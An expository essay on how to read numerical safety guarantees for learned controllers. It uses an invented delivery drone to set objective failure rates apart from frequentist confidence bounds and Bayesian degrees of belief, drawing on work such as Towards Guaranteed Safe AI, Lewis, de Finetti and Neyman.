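# What a guaranteed probability of safety means for a learned system

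## What a numerical safety guarantee for a learned system says

A numerical safety guarantee is a promise that the probability of a system causing a stated harm is below a stated number. Engineers have long made such promises about jet engines and nuclear reactors, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists comparable guarantees for artificial intelligence as a research goal. Two developers can quote the same number but promise different things, because "probability" can refer to random events such as gusts of wind, to chance variation in test results, or to how strongly the engineers believe the system is safe.

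Take a delivery drone. A developer has trained a small neural network to fly it, has frozen the network, and has then flown the drone 10,000 times in ordinary weather without a crash. (The flights are invented, but controllers of this kind exist.) The developer might now tell a regulator any of the following:

- "The chance of a crash per flight is below 1 in 10,000."
- "We are 95% confident that the crash rate is below 3 in 10,000."
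- "Given what we know, the probability of a crash on the next flight is 1 in 10,000."

The drone's chance of crashing on a flight is its failure rate, θ, the share of flights that would end in a crash if it kept flying indefinitely under the same conditions. This rate is a property of the drone and the conditions it flies in, so a developer's claim that θ is below 1 in 10,000 is true or false regardless of what tests anyone has run.

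"95% confident" means that the developer used a procedure that would give a correct bound in at least 95% of repeated test campaigns. The percentage reflects variation between campaigns, because the failure rate itself is fixed.

The phrase "given what we know" makes the probability depend on what a person or team knows. Here 1 in 10,000 is the developer's degree of belief that a single flight will fail. The developer gets this number by averaging over the failure rates that still seem possible, so it changes when the developer learns something, even if the drone stays the same.

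If θ is 2 in 10,000, the claim about the chance per flight is false, but the bound of 3 in 10,000 is correct. The belief of 1 in 10,000 is still sensible for someone who has seen 10,000 clean flights and little else, since a drone this unsafe produces such a record about one time in seven. If θ is 5 in 10,000, the bound is wrong too, even though the developer calculated it correctly. A drone like that completes 10,000 flights without a crash about 7 times in 1,000, and a 95% method allows for errors up to 5% of the time.

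In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) insist for this reason that anyone making a probabilistic assessment state which interpretation of probability they are using. They lean towards degrees of belief for safety analysis, because the events that matter most are too rare to count.

### Why nobody can look up the failure rate

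A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Engineers choose a general form of function, often a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score in simulation. According to Delseny and colleagues, data determine what a learned system does, whereas instructions essentially determine what a conventional program does.

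In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 neural networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), each for a different simulated quadrotor. They then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000. It has 2,084 parameters, turns observations directly into motor commands, and flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. It adapts to an unfamiliar machine within milliseconds, although nobody trained it to estimate the machine's weight or thrust explicitly. All 2,084 numbers would fit on a few sheets of paper, but a reader could not read off from them what the drone does in a crosswind on a weak battery, let alone how often it crashes.

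Safety engineers can estimate hardware failure rates by starting from the parts list and handbooks of component failure rates. For software, ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, considers only systematic design errors, which have a definite cause and can be removed by changing the design. On this view, software has no failure rate to estimate. Delseny and colleagues argue that this view does not hold for learned components, because their errors are partly random, and that the specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

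So somebody has to infer the rate from evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the general reason: learning replaces particular observations with a general model, and such models are "never provably correct". How often a system errs on the examples it has seen is only an estimate of how often it will err on new ones. (Hand-written controllers meet unpredictable gusts as well, of course, but their designers at least know why each line is there.)

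The rate also depends on the controller's environment. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, with an obstacle every minute, that makes 0.06 failures per hour of driving. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it makes 0.001. The same software's hourly failure rate differs by a factor of 60. Likewise, the drone's θ differs between a calm valley and a windy coast, so a figure without its conditions and unit of exposure means very little.

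### World model, safety specification and verifier

We can get evidence by flying the drone or by analysing a mathematical description of the drone and its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building guarantees for AI systems mainly through such analysis. Its scheme has three components.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the drone, it would contain equations of motion, a distribution of gusts and a description of sensor errors. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that the drone touches nothing except the landing pad. The verifier is the procedure that shows how far the system meets the specification within the world model. It does this with a proof, a bound or an estimate that converges with more computation.

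In symbols, let π be the controller and m the world model. For each state and action, m returns a probability distribution over what happens next and what the sensors will register. It may also return a set of such distributions, if the modeller would rather not commit to one. The specification φ assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a controller with a world model. In the drone's case this can be the probability, inside m, of a flight with no forbidden contact. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, say

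φ(π, m) ≥ 0.9999.

The result holds only relative to the world model, not the actual sky, and only relative to the specification. If the specification only restricts what the drone touches, a parcel that falls on somebody's head does not violate it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same qualification when it describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

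Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and want the calculation to include uncertainty about the world model. In their simple example, a proof shows that the system always meets its specification inside the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. One should then believe that the system will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a ten-minute flight with one decision per second, n is 600. If ε is one in a million, this probability is about 0.9994, which allows about 6 failures in 10,000 flights. That is six times the figure in the drone developer's promise, and all of it comes from doubt about the model, because the proof rules out failures inside the model.

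Assumptions about independence can matter even more. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two obstacle sensors that each miss one object in 100 would then both miss the same object once in 10,000. But if fog blinds both at once, the joint figure can be as bad as 1 in 100. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability that a software agent breaks a security policy, and does not assume independence. The bound holds however the errors of the component checks, such as a detector of personal data, are correlated. Bounds that avoid the independence assumption are usually larger.

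Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check), and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Ordinary testing, such as the drone's 10,000 flights, ranks near the bottom. A flight record has the advantage of needing no equations for the wind, but it relies on the assumption that later flights will come from the same mix of conditions as the test flights. That assumption can fail, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of human drivers who start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

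### What the probability can range over

Some of the uncertainty in these examples would remain even if the engineers knew every parameter, and some exists only because they lack information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Before a toss, nobody can do better than even odds on heads. Someone guessing whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may also give even odds, but could look up the answer in a dictionary. The usual terms are aleatoric uncertainty for the coin, here called chance, and epistemic uncertainty for the word, here called belief. A safety figure can account for either, as well as for two other sources of variation that come from how people build and test learned systems.

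**Noise in the environment.** The controller and the laws of motion stay fixed, and the randomness comes from gusts, sensor noise or birds. The probability is the share of flights on which this noise makes the drone crash. The failure rate θ is a probability of this type.

**The draw of the data.** Another week of test flights could have given another record for the same drone, and another training set could have given another controller. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, writes a guarantee that keeps this variation apart from the noise:

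P{ P{safe} ≥ 1 − β₁ } ≥ 1 − β₂.

The inner probability ranges over noise in the system's motion, which would be there even if the engineers had a perfect model. The outer one ranges over the data they happened to collect. With β₁ at 3 in 10,000 and β₂ at 5%, the guarantee is the drone developer's statement about being 95% confident. Other recent work uses the same form, including *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026), which applies it to a system that must stay safe forever. That paper assumes that the engineers know the dynamics exactly and lack only the distribution of the disturbances. In *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), which concerns safety certificates learned from sampled trajectories, the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate is "itself a random quantity", since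 a different sample would have produced a different certificate. People tend to think of a failure probability as a constant, which makes the outer probability easy to overlook.

Guarantees can also range over the training data, but the standard ones are very loose for large networks. Delseny and colleagues calculate that for a model of realistic complexity, a classical bound would need around 10¹⁵ training examples to determine the error to within 1 in 100,000. Testing the finished controller takes far less data.

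**Randomness in training.** A number called the seed fixes the random choices a training algorithm makes. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They then used a verifier to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that no small change to the pixels would alter a network's answer. At one size of change, the proofs succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The networks' accuracy did not reveal this spread, because it was almost the same for all ten, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Ten networks is a small sample, and some of the spread in proofs may reflect how hard a network is to verify within the five-minute limit rather than how robust it is.

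For a drone that is ready to launch, the training seed is already fixed, and θ has a single value for that network. The seed matters when the guarantee covers every controller that a training process produces, for instance when the developer retrains each month but still cites last year's flights. It also matters when someone selects the best of several controllers. Eschmann and colleagues remark that it is common in reinforcement learning to train with many seeds and keep the best result, though they did not need to do so themselves. If a developer chose the best of twenty controllers by their test flights and then cited those same flights as evidence, the chosen controller's results would partly reflect luck.

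**Belief about parameters.** Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, consider a car that must keep to its lane on a road whose friction the controller does not know. They represent the current belief about friction by a probability distribution H, and define the safety probability as an average over both H and the random motion of the car. Their theorem establishes that the controller keeps this probability above a threshold, but it puts no condition on how accurate H is. If H gives almost no weight to ice, the safety probability can be very high even as the car slides off an icy road.

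### From 10,000 clean flights to a belief about θ

Belief about the drone's failure rate works in the same way, and it takes three more definitions. Write D for the data, in this case 10,000 flights and no crash. The prior p(θ) is the distribution of belief over possible failure rates before anyone takes D into account. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of getting exactly these data if the failure rate were θ. If the flights are independent and all have the same θ, each ends safely with probability 1 − θ, so

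p(D | θ) = (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

| If the failure rate θ were | the probability of 10,000 clean flights would be |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |

The record all but rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It is much weaker evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, at which more than a third of such campaigns would have no failures. Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million safe miles, an autonomous car's failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the same arithmetic, that "probably" is weak, because a car that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

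The posterior p(θ | D) is the distribution of belief after the data. Bayes' rule gives it as the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the total is 1:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D),

where p(D) is the average of the likelihood over the prior. To see it at work, pretend that only two failure rates are possible, 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 10,000. An engineer who starts with even odds between them multiplies 0.5 by 0.37 and 0.5 by 0.05, rescales, and ends up 88% sure of the lower rate. A colleague who has seen similar drones do badly starts with only 10% on the lower rate, and after the same 10,000 flights ends up at 45%. Both have done the sum correctly. They disagree about the drone because they disagreed before it flew, and its failure rate is the same whichever of them the regulator asks.

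## One number from two kinds of uncertainty

A regulator who wants the probability of a crash on the next flight is asking for one number, and both engineers can supply it by averaging. The first gives 88% to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 12% to a rate of 3 in 10,000, which makes

0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 ≈ 1.2 in 10,000.

The colleague gives 45% to the lower rate and 55% to the higher one, and gets 2.1 in 10,000.

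The reasoning is short. If the failure rate is θ, the next flight crashes with probability θ. Nobody knows θ, so each possible value counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

P(crash on the next flight | D) = ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ.

The integral is the same kind of sum over a continuous range of rates, and its value is the predictive probability. The formula assumes that the next flight is like the recorded ones, so that the record D affects the prediction only through θ.

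Averaging over many possible models can take a lot of computing, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention that people sometimes use only the single most probable one. For the drone this would go badly wrong. Suppose the developer began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 10,000 clean flights the most probable rate is exactly zero, while the average is 1 in 10,002. (That average is the developer's "1 in 10,000", give or take.)

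Inserting a best guess can mislead even when the guess is sensible. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) considers a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Both vary randomly along bell curves, the resistance with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The failure probability is then 2.7 in 1,000. Suppose the engineers are unsure of the mean resistance and give even odds to 45 and 55. The failure probability is 10.1 in 1,000 if the mean is 45 and 0.6 in 1,000 if it is 55. The average is 5.4 in 1,000. That is twice the figure for a mean of 50, although 50 is still the engineers' best estimate, because lowering the mean by 5 adds more risk than raising it by 5 removes.

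### An average and a bound

The predictive probability does not show how sure anyone is about θ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare two coins. One is known to be fair. Nothing is known about the other, so every bias from always tails to always heads is equally likely. The probability of heads is 1/2 for both coins, because the calculation has "averaged out" the uncertainty about the second coin's bias.

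A developer can keep that uncertainty in view with a statement that has two numbers in it: with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, θ is at most ε. In symbols,

P(θ ≤ ε | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is a limit on the failure rate, and δ is the degree of belief that the rate is above that limit. With the same flat starting beliefs, 10,000 flights without a failure make the developer 95% sure that θ is at most 3 in 10,000. This is a credible bound. It happens to match the developer's earlier "95% confident" figure, but here the 95% is a degree of belief.

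A bound on the failure rate θ can't be converted into an average without knowing how probability is distributed above the bound. For example, two people can both be 95% sure that θ is at most 3 in 10,000 because they each give 95% to a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the first gives the other 5% to a rate of 4 in 10,000, the average is 1.15 in 10,000. If the second gives it to a rate of 1 in 10, the average is 51 in 10,000, so the second person expects 44 times as many crashes.

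In general, a two-number statement guarantees only that the average is at most ε + δ. At 95%, this allows an average of about 5 in 100. A developer who wants to promise a predictive probability of 1 in 10,000 from such a statement alone therefore needs δ to be below 1 in 10,000. The 95% that statisticians usually use is not enough unless the developer can also show that the remaining 5% is harmless.

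The average also doesn't determine the bound. An average of 1 in 10,000 could reflect complete certainty that θ is 1 in 10,000, or a two-thirds belief that the drone never crashes and a one-third belief that it crashes on 3 flights in 10,000. Regulators have to choose whether to compare the average or some percentile of belief with a threshold, and the choice can determine whether a system passes.

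### Two controllers with the same chance of crashing

Suppose now that the developer can buy one of two finished controllers.

Controller A crashes on 1 flight in 10,000, independently each time, and this rate is known exactly. Controller B may have a shared defect that brings down every drone running it. The engineers put the probability of the defect at 1 in 10,000, and without it the controller never crashes. So θ is certain to be 1 in 10,000 for A, and is either 0 or 1 for B. Someone launching a single drone faces a 1 in 10,000 probability of a crash with either controller.

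Then the developer launches 10,000 drones, once each. The expected number of crashes is one with either controller, but the likely outcomes are very different. The table also includes the tested drone from before, with its 10,000 clean flights and the flat starting beliefs.

| | Controller A | Controller B | Tested drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash on any given flight | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
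| No crash in 10,000 flights | 37% | 99.99% | 50% |
| Ten crashes or more | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss of all 10,000 drones | practically never | 1 in 10,000 | practically never |

With A, there is a 63% probability of at least one crash, and the developer should plan for one or two. The probability of losing the whole fleet is 10^-40,000. With B, there will almost certainly be no crashes, but if there are any, the whole fleet will be lost.

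Which is safer depends on the harm in question, and "1 in 10,000 per flight" isn't enough information to decide. If each drone carries a vaccine shipment and the hospitals keep spares, one crash is a nuisance but losing every drone would be a disaster, so A is much safer. If a single crash would be a disaster, for example because the drones carry a pathogen, B is safer by a factor of more than 6,000.

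The tested drone is the realistic case, and its column is the most worrying. Its chance of a run with no crashes lies between those of the other two, but it is the most likely of the three to crash ten or more times. This is because its failure rate could easily be two or three times the average, and that higher rate would apply to every flight. From the developer's point of view, the correlation between any two flights is only about 0.0001, but over 10,000 flights that is enough to make ten or more crashes some 9,000 times as likely as with controller A.

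The same thing happens when one drone flies many times. If θ were known, the probability of n clean flights would be (1 − θ)ⁿ. If it is not known, the right figure is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over the posterior, and it is tempting to take a short cut by putting the average θ into the formula. But

average of (1 − θ)ⁿ ≥ (1 − average θ)ⁿ,

and the two sides agree only if n is 1 or θ is certain. For the tested drone, the probability of another 100,000 clean flights is 9%. The short cut gives 0.005%. So the short cut exaggerates the risk of at least one crash, and, as the table shows, it hides the risk of a great many.

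Learned systems are closer to B in one respect, because every drone that runs the same network has the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. The developer could run half the fleet on a second network. If each network has an independent 1 in 10,000 probability of a B-type defect, the probability of losing all the drones drops to 1 in 100 million, and the probability of losing half of them is about 2 in 10,000. The expected number of losses is still one. However, two networks trained on the same data may well have the same blind spot, just as fog can impair two sensors at once.

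### What a test flight can change

A cautious developer with controller B would launch one drone before the other 9,999. If it lands safely, the defect is absent and the rest can fly. If it crashes, the developer loses one drone instead of 10,000. This precaution cuts the expected loss from one drone to one ten-thousandth of a drone. It doesn't help with controller A, because the result of one flight gives no information about the next.

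In practice, a defect may be harder to detect. If B fails only below −10 °C, a test flight in June barely changes the probability the developer assigns to the defect. The staged launch works only if the test flight would trigger the defect the developer suspects.

This difference in what evidence can do is central to the philosopher David Lewis's account of chance in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Lewis imagines someone who is certain that a coin is fair but hears that it has come up heads in 86 of 100 tosses. Staying certain may be unreasonable, but as long as this person does, the right degree of belief in heads on the next toss is still 50%. The past tosses bear on the next one only as evidence about the coin's chance of heads, and this person is already certain of that chance. Lewis calls such uncertainty "resilient". The uncertainty about controller A is resilient,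 while one suitable flight removes the uncertainty about B.

### Whether chance exists as well as belief

Lewis held that science needs two concepts of probability, reasonable degree of belief and objective chance, and connected them with a rule called the Principal Principle. Let A be some outcome, X the proposition that its chance is x, and E any further evidence that bears on the outcome only by way of its chance. Then a reasonable initial belief function C has to satisfy

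C(A | X and E) = x.

In other words, people who are sure that the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 should believe to degree 1 in 10,000 that a crash will happen. The averaging formula depends on this principle, though it seems almost too obvious to state. The principle justifies the step from "the failure rate is θ" to "believe to degree θ that the next flight will crash". In Lewis's own example of averaging, someone gives 27% credence to a coin's having a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance, and 51% to an 80% chance. That person should believe to degree 62% that the coin will land heads.

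The weak spot is the condition on E. If a reliable witness saw the coin land heads, their report is direct evidence about the outcome, which Lewis calls inadmissible, and the rule no longer applies. According to *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, philosophers disagree about what counts as admissible. A similar problem arises in engineering. If a drone's motor sounds rough on the launch pad, the developer should stop quoting the average rate for drones of that type. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) raise a deeper worry, that the Principal Principle is in tension with the standard Bayesian claim that conditional degrees of belief are conditional probabilities.

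Lewis holds that chance belongs to the single case and changes with time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad turns, the chance at 11:30 may be 26%. Controller B fits this account. Before training, there may have been a real chance of 1 in 10,000 that an unlucky seed would produce the defect. After training, the defect is either present or absent, so a drone's chance of crashing is 1 or 0, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 describes only what the engineers believe. Lewis also denies that chance is the same thing as long-run frequency. A coin tossed forever could produce countless different sequences, and there is no single sequence that would have occurred. On this view, describing θ as the share of flights that would end in a crash helps us picture the chance but does not define it.

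The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that the whole apparatus of objective chance was unnecessary, because all probability is somebody's degree of belief. That seems to leave him with nothing for θ to be. His answer rests on a property called exchangeability. A sequence of flights is exchangeable for an engineer who thinks that only the number of crashes matters and their order does not: one crash on flight 3 is exactly as probable as one crash on flight 7,000. De Finetti proved that if this holds for a sequence that could go on without end, the engineer's beliefs have the form

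P(k crashes in a given order in n flights) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(θ) dθ.

So the engineer must reason as if there were an unknown failure rate with a distribution of belief over it, and as if the flights were independent once the rate is given. The failure rate comes out of a judgement of symmetry, and nobody has to believe in chances to use it. (The judgement can be wrong, of course. If the batteries wear out, late crashes are more probable than early ones and the flights are not exchangeable.)

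A follower of de Finetti can still distinguish controllers A and B by how strongly one crash should make the engineer expect another. After the first crash, the probability that the next drone will crash stays at 1 in 10,000 with A and rises to 1 with B. For the tested drone, it doubles to 2 in 10,000. These are all beliefs about observable flights, so the controllers differ in practice even if objective chance does not exist.

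*Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy* (Shahmoradi, 2018) makes a similar argument about scientific modelling. In a purely Bayesian system, it argues, all uncertainty is epistemic. For example, someone who knew everything about how a die was thrown could predict the result, and quantum limits on knowledge hardly matter at that scale. Shahmoradi suggests that what people call aleatoric uncertainty is often just imperfection in their models. Even so, his equations have separate terms for measurement noise and model inadequacy.

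Engineers mostly take a middle course. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argue that both schools are right but use the same word for different things. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which may be imaginary, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. To give probability a scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be 632 or lower. A person can have the same degree of confidence about a horse in a race or a reactor that nobody has built yet.

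Kaplan and Garrick then combine probability and frequency in what they call the "probability of frequency" framework. An analyst can describe a coin with one number, the probability of heads on the next toss, or with a curve that spreads belief over how often heads might come up in 10,000 tosses. The number is the curve's average, so one can calculate the number from the curve but not the curve from the number. The curve corresponds to the posterior and the number to the predictive probability. Kaplan and Garrick developed the framework partly because people who saw a calculated risk would always ask how confident the analysts were in it. That question hardly makes sense if the risk is itself a state of confidence. If the risk is a frequency, the analysts can answer that they are 90% sure it is no higher than some value.

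*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) applies a similar separation to reinforcement learning. It trains controllers with an inner measure of risk for random outcomes and an outer one for doubt about how the environment works. Its example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure how incomes are distributed. Blending all the possible distributions into one and averaging its bottom 5% gives a figure for the poor as the policymaker imagines them. Averaging the bottom 5% of each distribution separately, and then averaging the worst half of those results, protects the poor even if the policymaker's picture is fairly wrong. Blending would do no harm if the policymaker cared only about average income, but it matters when the goal concerns the bad end of a distribution, as safety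 goals usually do.

### Whether the distinction depends on the model

All this assumes that people can sort uncertainties into the two kinds. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) make the sorting depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them as saying that the concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

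Whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing knowledge depends on the model's inputs. Gusts are chance in a model without wind measurements, but if the drone has a laser that measures the air ahead, much of the same gust could be known. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance in an outcome that remains when all the model's inputs are given. The roll of a fair die is therefore purely aleatoric for a model with no inputs, but its variance falls to zero if the inputs include every relevant physical quantity. The paper adds that some sources of error, such as missing data or a world that changes after training, do not fit neatly into either class.

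For safety, at least, the distinction is less arbitrary than this makes it seem. Whatever the labels, the developer has to determine which uncertainties several flights share and which of them somebody could resolve before launch. A gust over one valley affects one drone, while an error in the model of all gusts affects the whole fleet. It is a serious mistake to treat a shared uncertainty as if it were independent for each drone, because that makes a controller like B look like a controller like A on paper. Li and colleagues complain that many authors still mix the two kinds of uncertainty in reliability calculations. They compare three ways of keeping them separate, one of which uses an outer layer of probability for belief and an inner layer for chance. They think the best choice depends on the available information and the purpose of the analysis.

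The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that keeping the layers apart can lead people to misread the upper and lower bounds on an estimated probability. A probability with its own error bars is also awkward to explain at a public hearing. But the alternative is to publish only the average, which is the same for A and B.

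### An event that can happen only once

Suppose a hospital needs a drone to fly a donor kidney tonight, on a single flight, and nobody will ever use the design again. Should the hospital care whether the controller is A or B?

The difference should not matter to the hospital, because the kidney is lost with probability 1 in 10,000 in either case, there is no second flight to be correlated with the first, and there is no time to learn anything. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant if somebody has to decide now. PNNL, a US national laboratory, cites a similar view among risk analysts, that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it doesn't change the lessons for the decision. PNNL set out to check how far the conclusions of one safety analysis depended on the labels. Someone may still trust A's figure more, since it comes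 from a known rate and B's is a judgement about a defect nobody has seen. That is a reason to examine the judgement and perhaps revise the 1 in 10,000. Once the hospital has settled on the figure, it can treat the two alike.

But few decisions are like the hospital's. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that people can often refuse or postpone a decision, or act to reduce their uncertainty. If the hospital has a spare hour and a second drone, B becomes the better choice, because a test flight can resolve the uncertainty about B.

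A yearly guarantee can leave the lifetime risk unclear, even for an accident that can happen only once. Suppose an accident would make the operator close down for good, and its probability in the first year is 1 in 10,000. If the same chance recurs every year, the probability of the accident within a century is about 1%. If the figure instead reflects doubt about whether the system has a defect that would cause the accident in the first year or never, the probability within a century is still 0.01%. The same first-year figure is therefore compatible with lifetime risks that differ by a factor of 100. For accidents that would end operation, a guarantee covering the whole lifetime is more useful because it limits that risk directly.

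A regulator sees many "single" events. If 10,000 companies each launch a different design, and each design has its own 1 in 10,000 probability of a fatal defect, the regulator should expect about one bad design, much as with controller A. If all the companies build on the same network, the regulator faces the same situation as with controller B, on a larger scale.

### A guarantee that consists entirely of belief

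Some recent guarantees for learned controllers are about belief only, with no chance in them at all. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, give a general definition of this type. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. For a drone, the set might contain every combination of position and speed from which it can still avoid the ground. Whether a set has this property depends on the true dynamics, which engineers have to learn from data D. Leung and Paré call a set S (1 − η)-Bayesian forward invariant if, for every fixed starting point in S,

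P(m : x_m(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0 | D) ≥ 1 − η.

Here m is a world model, x_m(t) is the state the system would be in at time t if m were true, and P is the posterior over models. Each model in this definition is deterministic, so under any one of them the system either stays in S forever or leaves it, and θ is 0 or 1, as for controller B. η therefore bounds the total posterior probability of the models under which the system leaves S.

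To get such a guarantee, Leung and Paré collect a set of models with posterior probability of at least 1 − η. They then design a safety filter, a program that checks each command before it reaches the machine. The filter lets the command through if that keeps the system in S under every model in the set, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. If the true model is in the set, the system stays safe, so the probability of safety is at least 1 − η.

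In one application, the unknown part is a machine's stored energy. The guarantee allows for uncertainty about both that energy and how the machine moves when left alone. If the estimate of each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the guaranteed probability of safety is at least 90%. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, the filter learned from only 25 noisy observations. The incoming commands would have broken limits on both position and energy, but the filter kept the mass well inside them.

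The guarantee covers all future time. That would be impossible if the system had a fixed chance of failing every hour, because even a small chance would make failure practically certain over enough hours. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as the manufacturer builds more copies, but the copies share the same dynamics, so the remaining 10% uncertainty applies to all of them together.

Leung and Paré also checked their figures by repeated simulation. In each trial they drew new measurement noise, learned the model again and recorded whether the mass broke a limit. Violations became more common as they allowed more doubt, and rarer as they supplied more data. But they used the same spring in every trial and varied only the data, whereas the guarantee is defined for one set of data and many possible springs. A direct test would draw a new spring from the starting beliefs each time. Their trials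 measure how often the method fails on one particular spring, which is useful to know but is a different probability from the one in the guarantee.

A drone in gusty air needs two layers of probability, one for the gusts and one for the models. Wang and colleagues define a safety probability for a car on a road of unknown friction that averages over both kinds of uncertainty. A value of 99% could mean that the car skids on one trip in 100 whatever the road, or that it skids every time on ice but nowhere else, and the driver puts the probability of ice at 1%.

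## Frequentist guarantees and how often the method is right

Averaging over icy and dry roads requires a probability of ice, and a regulator may ask where it came from. Frequentist statistics offers guarantees that need no such prior probability. Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, worked out the theory in a 1937 paper on estimation. He argued that the quantities people want to estimate are usually unknown constants, so a probability distribution over them has no meaning. He added that even when a quantity does vary at random, people seldom know its distribution.

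If the drone's failure rate θ is a constant, it is below 3 in 10,000 with probability 1 or probability 0. Neyman gave up on such statements and attached the probability to the data instead. Before the flights begin, it makes sense to ask how likely the developer's bound, U, is to end up at or above θ. In its modern form, the requirement for a 95% upper bound is

P(U ≥ θ) ≥ 0.95, whatever the value of θ.

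The 95% is the confidence level. The share of test campaigns that actually give a correct bound is the method's coverage.

### The rule of three

Suppose the developer plans n flights and none of them ends in a crash. The bound is the failure rate at which the probability of such a record, (1 − θ)ⁿ, has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 flights this makes 3 in 10,000. The approximation is good because ln(0.05) is −2.996.

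To check the coverage, we also need to know what the developer would have reported after a crash. The same method gives a bound of 4.7/n for one crash, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, even the lowest possible bound exceeds it, so the developer is always right. If the true rate is 4 in 10,000, the developer is wrong only after a clean record, which happens in 1.8% of campaigns. The worst case is a true rate just above 3 in 10,000, where the bound is too low 5% of the time.

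### What the 95% leaves open

According to Neyman, once the data are in, we can't say that this drone's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 3 in 10,000. He considers whether one may make this kind of statement, and his answer is "obviously in the negative". He compares the statistician with a casino owner, who knows how often the house will win over a long series of games, however the gamblers bet. But seeing where the ball stopped in one game of roulette doesn't help the owner guess how anybody bet.

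In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) call this conclusion the "fundamental confidence fallacy". They quote a later paper in which Neyman describes using an interval as a decision to behave as if the true value were inside it. He says this decision involves no belief about the value.

How often the method is right overall can differ greatly from how often it is right in the cases a regulator sees. Suppose 1,000 developers each fly a drone 10,000 times, and every drone has a failure rate of 5 in 10,000. About 7 developers will see no crashes and report an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Another 34 will see one crash and report a bound of 4.7 in 10,000. Those 41 bounds are too low and the other 959 are correct, so the method is right 96% of the time, as guaranteed. But if only the developers who saw no crashes apply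 for a licence, all seven bounds the regulator receives are wrong.

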